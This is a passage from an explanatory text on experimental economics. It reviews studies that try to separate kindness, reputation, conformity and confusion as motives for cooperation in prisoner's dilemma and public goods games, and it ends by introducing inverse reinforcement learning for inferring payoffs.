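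Preferences may still shift after a shock. Castillo and Hernandez (2025), in *Persistence of individual and social preferences in rural settings*, interviewed the heads of 1,262 smallholder households in four waves between 2019 and 2022. Trust in others and perceptions of generosity declined during the pandemic and stayed lower over three years. These were interview answers, however, and perceptions of generosity may reflect beliefs about other people more than a preference. Average trust can also fall while the most trusting people remain the most trusting.

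### From giving to repeated cooperation

A dictator game takes a few minutes and a repeated prisoner's dilemma much longer, so it would be useful if giving in the dictator game predicted cooperation in the repeated game. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) tested this with 278 people from the experiment on accidental defections described earlier (δ = 7/8, with one move in eight reversed). The benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4, and cooperation could be an equilibrium at every ratio except 1.5.

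After the last supergame, participants divided $6 between themselves and someone who would take part in a later study. They gave $1.07 on average, and 45% gave something. Giving did not differ significantly between the four treatments, although cooperation did.

The comparison of giving and cooperation covers 240 people. At b/c = 1.5, people who gave something cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than those who gave nothing (standard error 8). In the other three treatments combined, the difference was only 4 points (standard error 5). In the strategy estimates, people who gave nothing were more likely to use Always Defect at b/c = 1.5 but, if anything, less likely at the higher ratios.

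Dreber and colleagues conclude that altruism helps to explain cooperation only where self-interest doesn't already support it. This is plausible, but the evidence for a difference between the treatments is modest. The standard errors are so large that the gaps of 16 and 4 points differed significantly only when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as gender and attitude to risk. The result for the higher ratios is also compatible with a gap of up to 14 points.

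They then asked whether inequity aversion could explain the strategies people used. They calculated what each of 11 strategies would earn on average against the mix of strategies in the experiment and converted the earnings into utility with α = 2 and β = 0.6, values Fehr and Schmidt had suggested for the fair-minded part of the population. The table shows five of the strategies.

| | Share, b/c = 1.5 | Money | Utility | Share, b/c = 4 | Money | Utility |
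|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 29% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 23% | 21.0 | 9.8 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 15% | 2.9 | −0.3 | 0% | 28.8 | 20.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.4 | −3.7 | 7% | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 1.5 | −11.3 | 20% | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| Always Cooperate | 0% | −1.3 | −28.7 | 6% | 28.1 | −6.5 |

A theory based on money alone doesn't explain why many people cooperated at b/c = 1.5, where Always Defect earned the most, or why 23% used Always Defect at b/c = 4, where it earned the least of the 11 strategies. Inequity aversion doesn't explain either result, because under it Always Defect still has the highest utility at b/c = 1.5 and a low utility at b/c = 4.

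It also creates a new problem at b/c = 4, where the strategy with the highest utility is suspicious tit-for-tat, which nobody seems to have used. Lenient strategies such as tit-for-two-tats were common and earned the most money, but they have a lower utility because they sometimes leave the player far behind a defector, and an α of 2 penalizes that heavily. Dreber and colleagues tried three other pairs of α and β and got similar results.

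Simple altruism did better at b/c = 1.5, where a weight of 0.22 on the partner's payoff and 1 on one's own fitted behaviour fairly well. But at b/c = 4 it favoured Always Cooperate and tit-for-three-tats, which together accounted for only 15% of players. Dreber and colleagues did not test theories of reciprocity, which they consider too flexible to make clear predictions in repeated games.

### Why transfer is often weak

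Blanco and colleagues found weak correlations in sessions that lasted about 50 minutes, so preferences that change over months can't explain them. A person's preferences might still change between games within a session. Blanco and colleagues think it may be a matter of taste whether to call that an unstable preference or several stable motives that different games bring out.

Another possibility is that they used the wrong utility function. They relied mostly on tests that use only the ranking of students by envy or guilt, so their conclusions would not change if the dislike of inequality grew faster or slower with the gap in payoffs. With two players, a concern for efficiency only rescales α and β, and the Bolton-Ockenfels model makes essentially the same predictions. Another theory based on outcomes therefore seems unlikely to help much.

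Students who cooperated as second movers were also more likely to cooperate as first movers (a correlation of 0.43), which inequity aversion does not predict. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people expect others to behave as they would themselves. If so, some of the consistency between games comes from beliefs rather than preferences.

Noise could explain more of the weak transfer than the individual results suggest. The second mover's choice after the first mover cooperated had a correlation of 0.34 with guilt, 0.49 with ultimatum offers and 0.41 with contributions. Suppose all four measures reflect one general willingness to cooperate, which the second mover's choice measures perfectly and the other three measure with unrelated errors. The correlation between guilt and offers should then be 0.34 × 0.49 = 0.17, and the observed correlation is 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.14 for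 guilt and contributions (observed 0.13) and 0.20 for offers and contributions (observed 0.19).

The fit is good, but it is hard to see why a single yes-or-no choice would be so much more accurate than the other measures. If the same people made every decision twice, researchers could estimate how reliable each measure is and correct the correlations for noise.

The Zurich data contain more direct evidence of noise. Bruhin and colleagues' separate estimates for each student predicted behavior in the trust games no better than the three types did. Using both raised the explained variation only from 34.9% to 37.4%. The individual estimates capture real differences within each type, but apparently also contain enough error to cancel most of the benefit of capturing them.

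Contrary to the predictions, students averse to being behind returned trust on average, and altruists punished unkind partners. Noise doesn't explain these differences, because averaging over many students removes most of it. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in these games than in the choices used to estimate preferences. Blanco and colleagues similarly argue that their measure of guilt, which comes from a dictator game, can't capture reciprocity because the recipient has done nothing to reciprocate.

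A correct model with perfectly stable preferences would sometimes predict weak transfer. In Dreber and colleagues' experiment at b/c = 4, Always Defect earned 21 points and tit-for-two-tats almost 30. A selfish player who knew this would cooperate, and so would an altruist, so giving in the dictator game would be a weak predictor of how they played. At b/c = 1.5 cooperating cost money, which gave selfish and altruistic players a reason to play differently.

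## Is cooperation kindness, reputation, conformity or error?

A player may cooperate to help the partner, to keep the partner cooperating, to do what others do, or because they have misunderstood the game. All four can lead to the same moves, so researchers design experiments that remove one reason and measure how much cooperation is left.

### Reputation

Two selfish players who both know that their prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds should never cooperate. In round ten, cooperating can't benefit them later, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies back to round one. In experiments, however, pairs often cooperate for several rounds.

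Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that even selfish players can have good reason to cooperate. They changed one assumption, so that one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat. If the other player is actually selfish, defecting first would reveal this, and both would then defect until the end. A selfish player therefore gains by imitating tit-for-tat until the end is near.

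Suppose two rounds are left, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and a selfish player has cooperated so far. The partner plays tit-for-tat with probability p. Otherwise, the partner is selfish and defects in both rounds. The player will defect in the last round, so their only choice is whether to cooperate in the round before. The table shows the player's total payoff over both rounds.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner is selfish |
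|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating gains 2 points against a tit-for-tat partner and loses 1 against a selfish one. If p is the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating is worthwhile when 2p is at least 1 − p, so p must be at least 1/3. With the payoffs from the first section (12, 7, 4 and 0), p must be at least 4/7.

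Earlier in the game, a much smaller chance of tit-for-tat can be enough, because a selfish partner also imitates tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, their formula implies that the player who might be tit-for-tat will play that way while more than 62 rounds remain. This doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round game, but they note that their limits are loose and cooperation can last much longer.

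Cooperation can survive even when both players know that neither is restricted to tit-for-tat, as long as one of them isn't sure that the other knows it. If the doubt is instead about whether people enjoy mutual cooperation, both players must have it, and cooperation is only one of several possible equilibria.

The theory predicts that people will cooperate early, stop near the end, and cooperate more when tit-for-tat partners are more likely. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with four groups who each made 200 choices. One group played 20 supergames of ten rounds, and another, the strangers, played 200 single rounds. The other two groups also played ten-round supergames but had a chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other.

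Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) summarise the results in the online appendix to *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. People cooperated most when they had a 50% chance of meeting the computer, and least when they played as strangers. By the end of the session, the three groups in repeated games cooperated more than 60% of the time in round one, more than half the time for at least six rounds, and less than 10% in round ten. In two of those groups, the first defection came later as players gained experience, although learning to reason backwards from the last round should have made them defect earlier.

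The strangers couldn't build a reputation, and their cooperation rate was below 30% in the last ten rounds. Andreoni and Miller report that the rate didn't decline over the 200 rounds, and conclude that a significant number of people are altruistic. Some of this cooperation could be error, however, because in the first section's calculation for the same payoffs, selfish but careless players cooperate about 15% of the time.

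A later experiment casts doubt on the details of the theory. In 2015, Caleb Cox and colleagues let first movers see how second movers had played in earlier games. Under the theory, cooperation should have fallen, because a selfish second mover whose record is visible can't pass for a tit-for-tat player. Embrey and colleagues report that it rose. Cox and colleagues suggest that people plan to play tit-for-tat until some round and then defect, with only a rough guess about when their partner will do the same.

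### Choosing separately for the last round

A player who stops cooperating in the last round may be selfish, or may be a conditional cooperator who would return cooperation even then but expects the partner to defect. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, distinguished the two with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In every round, players stated one move in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Second movers also stated a response to each possible first move, so their choices didn't depend on what they expected the first mover to do.

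In the main treatment, 30 pairs each played one supergame with δ = 0.6. The payoffs (33, 22, 15 and 10) meant that players who knew each other to be selfish could not sustain cooperation. The table shows what second movers chose.

| | While the game continues | In the last round | Share of choices | Share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defect | Defect | 44% | 0% |
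| Reputation building | Copy the first mover | Defect | 33% | 57% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copy the first mover | Copy the first mover | 6% | 14% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% | 17% |
| Other | | | 13% | 12% |

Strategic motives accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperation, and 31% came from people who would also have cooperated in the last round. These figures are rough because they rest on 30 people. In the last round, second movers returned cooperation 21% of the time, but about a third of those choices came with a plan to defect on the same first mover if the game continued. Neither reciprocity nor reputation predicts this combination, so some of these choices are probably errors.

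Overall, cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in earlier ones. Reuben and Suetens attribute slightly more than half of that drop to first movers who expected to be exploited, about 40% to second movers who no longer had a reason to cooperate, and hardly any to second movers reacting to the extra defections.

Strategic cooperation isn't always well calculated, though. Building a reputation earned second movers an expected 48.0 points, compared with 48.1 for always defecting. In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens designed games in which returning cooperation only while the game continues loses money whatever a player believes about the partner. That strategy was still one of the most common cooperative ones. People may be applying a habit from everyday life, where few relationships have an announced last round.

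In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) studied 132 students who exchanged favours. In each round, a computer drew a payoff for each of two players. The total was never negative, but one player often stood to lose. The players received these payoffs if both approved, and nothing otherwise. Accepting a loss was therefore a favour to the partner. Each supergame lasted at least six rounds, after which the chance of another round (δ) was 0.8.

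A selfish player who wants favours in return should accept losses up to a fixed limit, however much the partner gains. Cabral and colleagues calculated an equilibrium in which this limit was 27 points. An altruist should accept larger losses when the partner gains more, and a reciprocator should accept larger losses when the partner has been kind.

Cabral and colleagues classify 98 students (74%) as strictly selfish because only the students' own payoffs significantly affected their choices. The partner's payoff also mattered to 26 students, and the partner's past kindness mattered to five. This method probably exaggerates selfishness, because it counts a motive as absent if its effect on one person's choices is too weak to be statistically significant.

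Announcing the last round tests this more directly. When partners changed after every supergame, students accepted 19% of losses before the last round and 11% in a round they knew was the last. By that measure, only about two fifths of the favours were strategic. The 11% comes from 98 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 17%. When partners stayed together for all ten supergames, announcing the last round made little difference, presumably because they would soon meet again.

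Past kindness also had an effect that didn't show up in the round-by-round analysis. Among students who kept the same partner and didn't know which round was the last, those whose partner had been kinder in the first five supergames tended to accept larger losses in the last five. The version Cabral and colleagues published in 2014 also reports a subtler influence of past kindness.

### Error

In an ordinary public goods game, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. Nobody can contribute less than that, so a selfish player's mistakes always look like generosity. If a fifth of a group choose at random between contributing nothing and everything they have, and the rest contribute nothing, the group will contribute 10% of its money on average without anyone being kind.

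If contributions are mistakes, people should make them even when nobody benefits, and should make fewer as they learn. Andreoni (1995) tested this in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* by paying some players according to how their earnings ranked within the group. The prizes were fixed, so contributing couldn't raise the group's total pay and only helped other players outrank the contributor.

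According to the blog post *Kindness or confusion in public good* (2017), players paid by rank contributed about 30% of their money at first and 5% by the end. Players paid in the usual way started just above 50% and fell to 30%. If the contributions of players paid by rank measure confusion, then confusion accounts for more than half of ordinary contributions at first and about a sixth at the end. Andreoni concluded that, on average, about half of cooperation came from people who understood the game and chose to be kind.

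This comparison assumes that people are equally confused in both games. But paying by rank may make it more obvious that contributing helps a rival. If so, the experiment underestimates confusion in the ordinary game.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban kept the ordinary payoffs but replaced the other group members with computers, so that no other person could benefit from a contribution. They attributed about half of all contributions, and all of the decline in contributions over time, to confusion.

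Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in a comment on that study, found a smaller role for confusion. They withheld the information players needed to understand the game, so players could learn only by trial and error. This kind of learning explained 41% of the change in contributions in the ordinary game, which Bayer and colleagues treat as a lower limit on the influence of confusion. In a 2012 version, they add that simple learning can't produce the patterns researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

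### Do conditional cooperators understand the game?

Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced a popular test for conditional cooperation in 2001. Players fill in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half contribute more when the others do, and many economists take this as evidence that they want to be fair to people who cooperate.

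Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, gave people the same task but told them the other group members were computers. The same types of player appeared. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half of the players again looked like conditional cooperators, although they had answered questions meant to ensure they understood the game. Conditional cooperators were also more likely than free riders to misunderstand it.

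Fairness to computers is not a plausible motive, so the test can't identify fair-minded people by itself. But this doesn't show that the same players would be selfish towards people if they understood the game. The format may also encourage matching, since a table of other people's contributions can make players think their own should depend on them. The dice experiment described earlier used a simpler game, and people in it responded about three quarters less when no person had chosen the amount.

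The main reply to the claim that players cooperate by mistake is that most of them understand the game. In two experiments published in 2024, Wang and colleagues required players to answer every question in a quiz correctly before continuing. By their measure, 2.5% of players misunderstood the game in the first experiment and 4% in the second, and they concluded that confusion can't explain cooperation.

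Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, call that conclusion misleading. In the second experiment, 74% of players still got Burton-Chellew and colleagues' comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz. Players also contributed more to groups of computers when the computers contributed more.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as understanding. A player can work out the payoffs in a few examples without realising that contributing nothing earns the most whatever the others do. The second kind of understanding is the relevant one here, because someone who lacks it may contribute in order to make money. So the 74% is a serious problem for Wang and colleagues' conclusion, unless many of those players misread the question.

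Another reply comes from a 1988 experiment in which Andreoni unexpectedly restarted a public goods game where contributions had been falling, and they recovered. If the fall had come only from people learning that contributing loses money, a restart shouldn't have reversed it. But *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, a talk on newer experiments, attributes the recovery to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. Someone who wrongly thinks that contributing can be profitable if others contribute too has a selfish reason to try again.

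*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* also argues that confusion can't explain how people contribute, but accepts that it may matter more in one-shot games and at the start of repeated ones. That would be a problem for the table test, which people usually complete before they have played the game.

Burton-Chellew (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, varied what players could see between rounds. Contributions fell most when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what others had contributed. We would expect this if they were learning how to make money. If they were conditional cooperators disappointed with their group, seeing others' contributions should have mattered more.

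Most players in that study also said they wanted to make as much money as possible. This is weaker evidence, because people can want money and still care about others. The results on earnings show that many people contribute less once they understand the game better, but some may keep contributing for other reasons.

### Conformity

A player who contributes more when others do may be returning a favour or copying them. People might copy because they want to fit in, or because they think others know how to play. In an ordinary public goods game, the people a player might copy are also the people whose contributions benefit that player, so copying and reciprocity predict the same response.

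An experimenter can separate reciprocity from conformity by showing players the contributions of people who can't affect their payoffs. In *Conformity and Reciprocity in Public Good Provision* (2005), Nicholas Bardsley and Rupert Sausgruber let players respond both to their own group and to another group whose contributions made no difference to their earnings. A reciprocator has no reason to respond to the other group, because its members have done nothing for them, but a conformist does.

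Bardsley and Sausgruber estimated that conformity accounts for roughly a third of the tendency to contribute more when others do. For example, if a player contributes 6 extra tokens when their own group's average rises by 10, and 2 extra when another group's average rises by the same amount, conformity accounts for 2 of the 6. That leaves 4 to be explained by reciprocity, a dislike of unequal payoffs, and any mistakes the player makes only in response to their own group.

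Conformity and error also overlap, because someone who doesn't understand the game might reasonably copy people who seem to understand it, even people in another group. The share of contributions attributed to conformity therefore probably includes some confusion, so adding it to another study's estimate of confusion would count some contributions twice.

### Kindness

These studies treat kindness as whatever cooperation the other explanations don't account for. It can include altruism, guilt, a taste for fairness and a wish to reward good intentions. It is easiest to look for in the move of a player who has seen the partner cooperate and knows there are no more rounds. This player has no reputation to build and no need to guess the partner's move.

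The table compares three experiments of this kind. The middle column shows the smallest weight a player must put on the partner's payoff for returning cooperation to be worthwhile, where the weights on the player's own payoff and the partner's add up to one.

| | Weight needed | Second movers who return cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues | 0.30 | 38% |
| Miettinen and colleagues | 0.44 | at least 38% |
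| Reuben and Suetens, last round | 0.48 | 21% |

The last figure comes from 30 people, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. Otherwise the results are fairly consistent with each other and with the 40% of students whom Bruhin and colleagues classed as strongly altruistic.

Careless play alone can't easily explain these rates. In Miettinen and colleagues' game, the second mover gives up 20 points by cooperating if the first mover cooperated, and 5 if the first mover defected. Selfish players who make mistakes less often when they would lose more points should therefore cooperate more with defectors than with cooperators. Yet 36 of the 96 students cooperated only with cooperators. Conformity is harder to rule out, because these students may have copied the first mover.

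Long experience also makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for cooperation. Embrey and colleagues describe a study by Mao and colleagues (2017) in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas over 20 weekdays. During the first week, people began to defect in earlier rounds, but cooperation then mostly stabilised. About 40% never defected first, even though this cost them a significant amount of money. After so many games, they were very unlikely to have missed that defecting in the last round pays more.

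Estimates from public goods games vary much more. Andreoni attributed about half of all cooperation to kindness, while Burton-Chellew and colleagues found the same types of player whether or not anyone could benefit. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) estimated altruism and error together and found that altruism varied between individuals, especially among men. The disagreement comes partly from differences in the games and instructions, and partly from how researchers define the share due to kindness.

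Suppose that 50 of 100 players contribute because they are confused. Of the other 50, who understand the game, 10 contribute out of kindness, so there are 60 contributors. If computers replace the other group members, the 10 kind players stop contributing and the 50 confused ones keep contributing. A researcher would conclude that confusion explains 83% of contributions and kindness 17%.

Suppose the researcher instead explains the game until everyone understands it. If the confused players are as kind as the others, 10 of them will keep contributing, which leaves 20 contributors, a third of the original number. The estimated share due to kindness has doubled, although the players are the same. An experiment with computer partners can't measure how kind the confused players would be if they understood the game, because confusion alone makes them contribute.

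## Which experiments can separate motives that predict the same moves?

An experiment can separate two motives only if they predict different moves in it. Experimenters can look for a game where the predictions differ, or keep the payoffs the same and change one feature that matters to only one motive. Cox's three trust games, the mini-ultimatum games, computer partners and announced last rounds all follow this principle.

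### Four players in four games

Consider four players:

- The selfish player cares only about their own payoff.
- The altruist puts a weight of 0.7 on their own payoff and 0.3 on the other player's.
- The inequity-averse player has an envy (α) of 0.75 and a guilt (β) of 0.4.
- The reciprocator is selfish until the other player does something kind, and then uses the altruist's weights.

The table shows what each would choose, with the chooser's payoff first.

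| Game | Options | Selfish | Altruist | Inequity-averse | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | 5, 5 or 8, 2 (sure to be rejected) | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Sharing | 12, 4 or 10, 10 | 12, 4 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 12, 4 |
| Gift | 10, 10 or 9, 15 | 10, 10 | 9, 15 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Returned favour | 10, 10 or 9, 15 | 10, 10 | 9, 15 | 10, 10 | 9, 15 |

The last two games give the chooser the same options, but in the returned favour, the other player has just turned down a split of 16 points for themselves and 4 for the chooser. Whatever the chooser does next, the other player gets at least 1 point less than in that split, and the chooser gets at least 5 more.

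The ultimatum offer doesn't separate any of the four players, because even the selfish one offers half to avoid rejection. Sharing and the returned favour are the only pair that separates all four. Sharing and the gift don't separate the selfish player from the reciprocator, and the gift and the returned favour don't separate the selfish player from the inequity-averse one.

However, this depends on how strong the motives are. An altruist with a weight of 0.2 on the other's payoff would keep 12 in the sharing game but give in the returned favour, like the reciprocator. Adding the gift game separates the two, because this altruist gives there too. Real players also make mistakes, so an experimenter would need several versions of each game.

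### Asking for every response in advance

Few people would turn down 16 points to help a stranger, so experimenters would rarely see whether the favour is returned. The strategy method avoids this problem by asking second movers to state a response to every possible first move, with only the response to the actual move counting. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, give an example from Charness and Rabin's experiments in which only 5 of 66 first movers let the second mover decide, but the strategy method gave the experimenters 66 responses instead of 5.

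People might respond differently to a move they only imagine. Brandts and Charness reviewed 29 comparisons between answers given in advance and responses to actual moves. They found no difference in 16, a difference in four and mixed results in nine. One of the 16 was Reuben and Suetens' experiment with separate choices for the last round. Its second movers cooperated about as often when they knew the first mover's choice as when they answered in advance.

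Punishment seems more sensitive to the method. In one experiment, people punished a partner who had deceived and harmed them 28% of the time when deciding in advance and 56% of the time after seeing the move. In another, where punishment cost little, the rates were 0% and 42%. All five studies of punishment that Brandts and Charness compare found less punishment when people decided in advance.

*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports the largest test, an online experiment in which over 8,000 people played a prisoner's dilemma with a first and second mover and a small ultimatum game. The strategy method didn't appear to change how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. It did make them less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers, which suggests they made fewer mistakes. The evidence is stronger for simple, neutrally worded games, and it doesn't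 rule out an effect when a partner's deception makes people angry.

*Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* argues that the two methods are strategically equivalent if their payoffs differ only in scale and starting point. Paying the same amounts of money may not meet this condition, because a responder might, for example, dislike committing to reject an offer that may never come.

If the strategy method weakens punishment, it will make some reciprocators look selfish. Comparisons between treatments are safer, because Brandts and Charness know of no case in which a treatment had an effect under the strategy method but not when people responded to actual moves.

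### Making partners defect

A scripted partner can produce the defections needed to distinguish repeated-game strategies. In the table, the partner defects in rounds two and three.

| | Moves in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Scripted partner | C D D C C |
| Always Cooperate | C C C C C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C D C |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D D C |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D |

Five rounds are enough to tell all four strategies apart if the player makes no mistakes. Waiting for a partner to defect by accident would take much longer. If the partner defects by accident in 1% of rounds, two accidents in a row occur in fewer than one in a thousand ten-round supergames, so an observer could rarely tell tit-for-two-tats from Always Cooperate. More frequent errors would help, but Fudenberg and colleagues found that they also make people more lenient.

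A player who knows the partner is a scripted computer has no person to be kind to, but hiding the script is deception, which experimental economists generally don't allow. As a compromise, Andreoni and Miller told players that they might meet a computer.

Selfish players may not respond well to an opponent's strategy even when they know it. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) cites a study in which people knew they were playing against robots that used grim trigger but failed to play the most profitable response.

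### Asking players what they expect

By asking players what they expect their partners to do, an experimenter can keep human partners and still learn whether cooperating was profitable given those expectations. Aoyagi and colleagues (2024) did this in the published version of their study, in which 302 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 63, 51, 39 and 22. Some played games of exactly eight rounds, and others played games that continued after each round with probability δ = 7/8.

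After four ordinary supergames, players made a move in each round and then stated the chance, from 0 to 100, that their partner had cooperated. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning 50 points.

The questions about beliefs don't seem to have changed how people played. With δ = 7/8, first-round cooperation was about 11 percentage points higher once the questions began, but players were also more experienced by then. Controlling for experience reduced the difference to 2 points (standard error 3). This may not hold in other games, since Gill and Rosokha (2020), in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, cite a study by Croson in which asking for beliefs lowered cooperation in a single-round game.

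Players' average beliefs about cooperation were close to actual cooperation rates, and players took account of how the game would end. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance of cooperation in round eight below 60% if that round was the last, but above 95% if the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round (δ = 7/8).

To judge whether a strategy was profitable, Aoyagi and colleagues also needed beliefs about the partner's strategy. They explain the method with a player who thinks the partner uses Always Defect, Always Cooperate or grim trigger:

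1. Before round one, the player puts the chance of cooperation at 60%. Only Always Defect starts with a defection, so the player must give it 40%.
2. In round one, the player defects and the partner cooperates, which rules out Always Defect.
3. The player now puts the chance of cooperation at 10%. After the player's defection, Always Cooperate would cooperate and grim trigger would defect. Always Cooperate therefore had a tenth of the original 60%, or 6%, and grim trigger had 54%.

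This assumes that players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Allowing them to give too little weight to their initial beliefs didn't change the main results. The full method also allows for errors, and it pools people who seem to use the same strategy, because one person rarely encounters enough different histories.

The next table shows what the six most common strategies in each game would earn, given the beliefs of the players who used them, as a percentage of what the best strategy would earn. It counts only earnings above those from mutual defection.

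| | Eight rounds: share of players | Eight rounds: earnings | δ = 7/8: share of players | δ = 7/8: earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, but defect from round 6 | 8% | 100% | | |
| Grim trigger, but defect from round 7 | 30% | 100% | | |
| Grim trigger, but defect in round 8 | 22% | 90% | | |
| Grim trigger | 7% | 85% | 15% | 100% |
| Grim trigger after two rounds with a defection | | | 7% | 100% |
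| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 86% | 34% | 99% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | | | 9% | 100% |
| Always Cooperate | | | 10% | 61% |
| Always Defect | 12% | 29% | 9% | 100% |

Most of these strategies were close to the most profitable choice given what the players using them believed, so self-interest is enough to explain them, though an altruist might have made the same choices.

With δ = 7/8, the players who always cooperated are the main exception. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that these players expected about 80% of others to always cooperate and the rest to play tit-for-tat. Under those beliefs, a player earns 51 points a round by cooperating and about 59 by always defecting. A player who cooperates therefore gives up about 8 points a round, and the partner gains about 26. An altruist would accept that trade if they put a weight of about 0.23 or more on the partner's payoff, which is close to the average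 of 0.25 that Bruhin and colleagues found for people who are ahead.

However, this case for altruism depends on beliefs that the method measures poorly. In simulations, it wrongly assigned to tit-for-two-tats some of the belief that these players placed in Always Cooperate. The distinction matters because always defecting against tit-for-two-tats earns only about 45 points a round, less than cooperating, though defecting occasionally would still earn more.

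The low figure for Always Defect in the eight-round game is also uncertain. Someone who defects from the start sees the same moves from a partner who planned to cooperate for six rounds as from one who planned to cooperate for only one. Cooperating for longer would be profitable only with the partner who planned six rounds of cooperation.

A player's strategy may also shape their beliefs. Players who always defected when δ = 7/8 seemed to expect everyone else to do the same, although about four in five people cooperated in the first round. If they assumed that others resembled them, as Blanco and colleagues suggested people do, always defecting would seem reasonable to them no matter why they chose it.

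Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, had 394 students choose from a menu of ten strategies and estimate how common each was. This measures each person's beliefs directly, without assuming Bayes' rule, but only about strategies on the menu. In the first supergame, about half chose a strategy whose expected payoff, given their beliefs, was at least 95% of the maximum.

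Knowing what players believe about others can also help to show how many steps ahead they reason. A student might choose Always Defect because they think others choose at random, or because they think others believe that and will play accordingly.

### Choosing a game by calculation

An experimenter can calculate in advance how much a game is likely to reveal. Let p be the probability that one of two models is true. The uncertainty, in bits, is

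H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty about which model is correct is 1 when the models are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The information expected from a game is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after seeing the player's choice.

Suppose the experimenter thinks a player is equally likely to be the altruist or the inequity-averse player from the first table, and that both make logit choices with λ = 1.

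| | Sharing: chooses 10, 10 | Gift: chooses 9, 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if altruist | 60% | 69% |
| Probability if inequity-averse | 77% | 0.4% |
| Chance of altruist after this choice | 44% | 99% |
| Chance of altruist after the other choice | 63% | 24% |
| Expected information | 0.02 bits | 0.47 bits |

One choice in the gift game is as informative as about 19 choices in the sharing game. The sharing game is still useful for other comparisons, such as separating the selfish player from the inequity-averse one.

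In *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2025), Balietti, Klein and Riedl applied this idea to a game in which players have incomplete information. They collected data from five designs and found that the one chosen by calculation needed less data to distinguish between models than the one experts favoured. Their models concerned strategic behaviour, not social preferences. In *Game Design for Eliciting Distinguishable Behavior* (2019), Yang, Leqi and colleagues maximised a lower bound on the expected information for games too complex to calculate it exactly.

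An adaptive design repeats the calculation after each choice. Suppose the four players from the first table are equally likely and make no mistakes. The design could begin with the sharing game. A player who takes 12 must be selfish or a reciprocator. The returned favour comes next, because the gift game can't distinguish between those two. A player who chooses equal payoffs must be altruistic or inequity-averse, and the gift game can distinguish between them without needing a first mover.

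This requires fewer choices, but players who realise that their answers affect later options may choose strategically. The calculation also covers only the models on the list. For example, the altruist with a weight of 0.2 would take 12, give in the returned favour game and never reach the gift game, so the experimenter would misclassify the altruist as a reciprocator.

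## Can payoffs be worked out from play without assuming a particular motive?

Most of the methods so far start from a list of candidate strategies or motives. Computer scientists have tried to do without the list by looking for all the payoffs that would make the observed moves sensible, and only then asking whether those payoffs look like selfishness, altruism or something else.

### One player in a known environment

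Researchers call the single-player version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action in each situation, or state, has a given reward, and the task is to find the policy (a rule that gives an action in every state) that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the rewards from the policy.

Suppose a player faces a computer that plays grim trigger, with δ = 0.9. The player cooperates as long as the computer does and defects once it starts punishing. An observer knows this policy but not the rewards T, R, P and S. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 10R and defecting earns T + 9P, so the policy is optimal if

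10R ≥ T + 9P and P ≥ S

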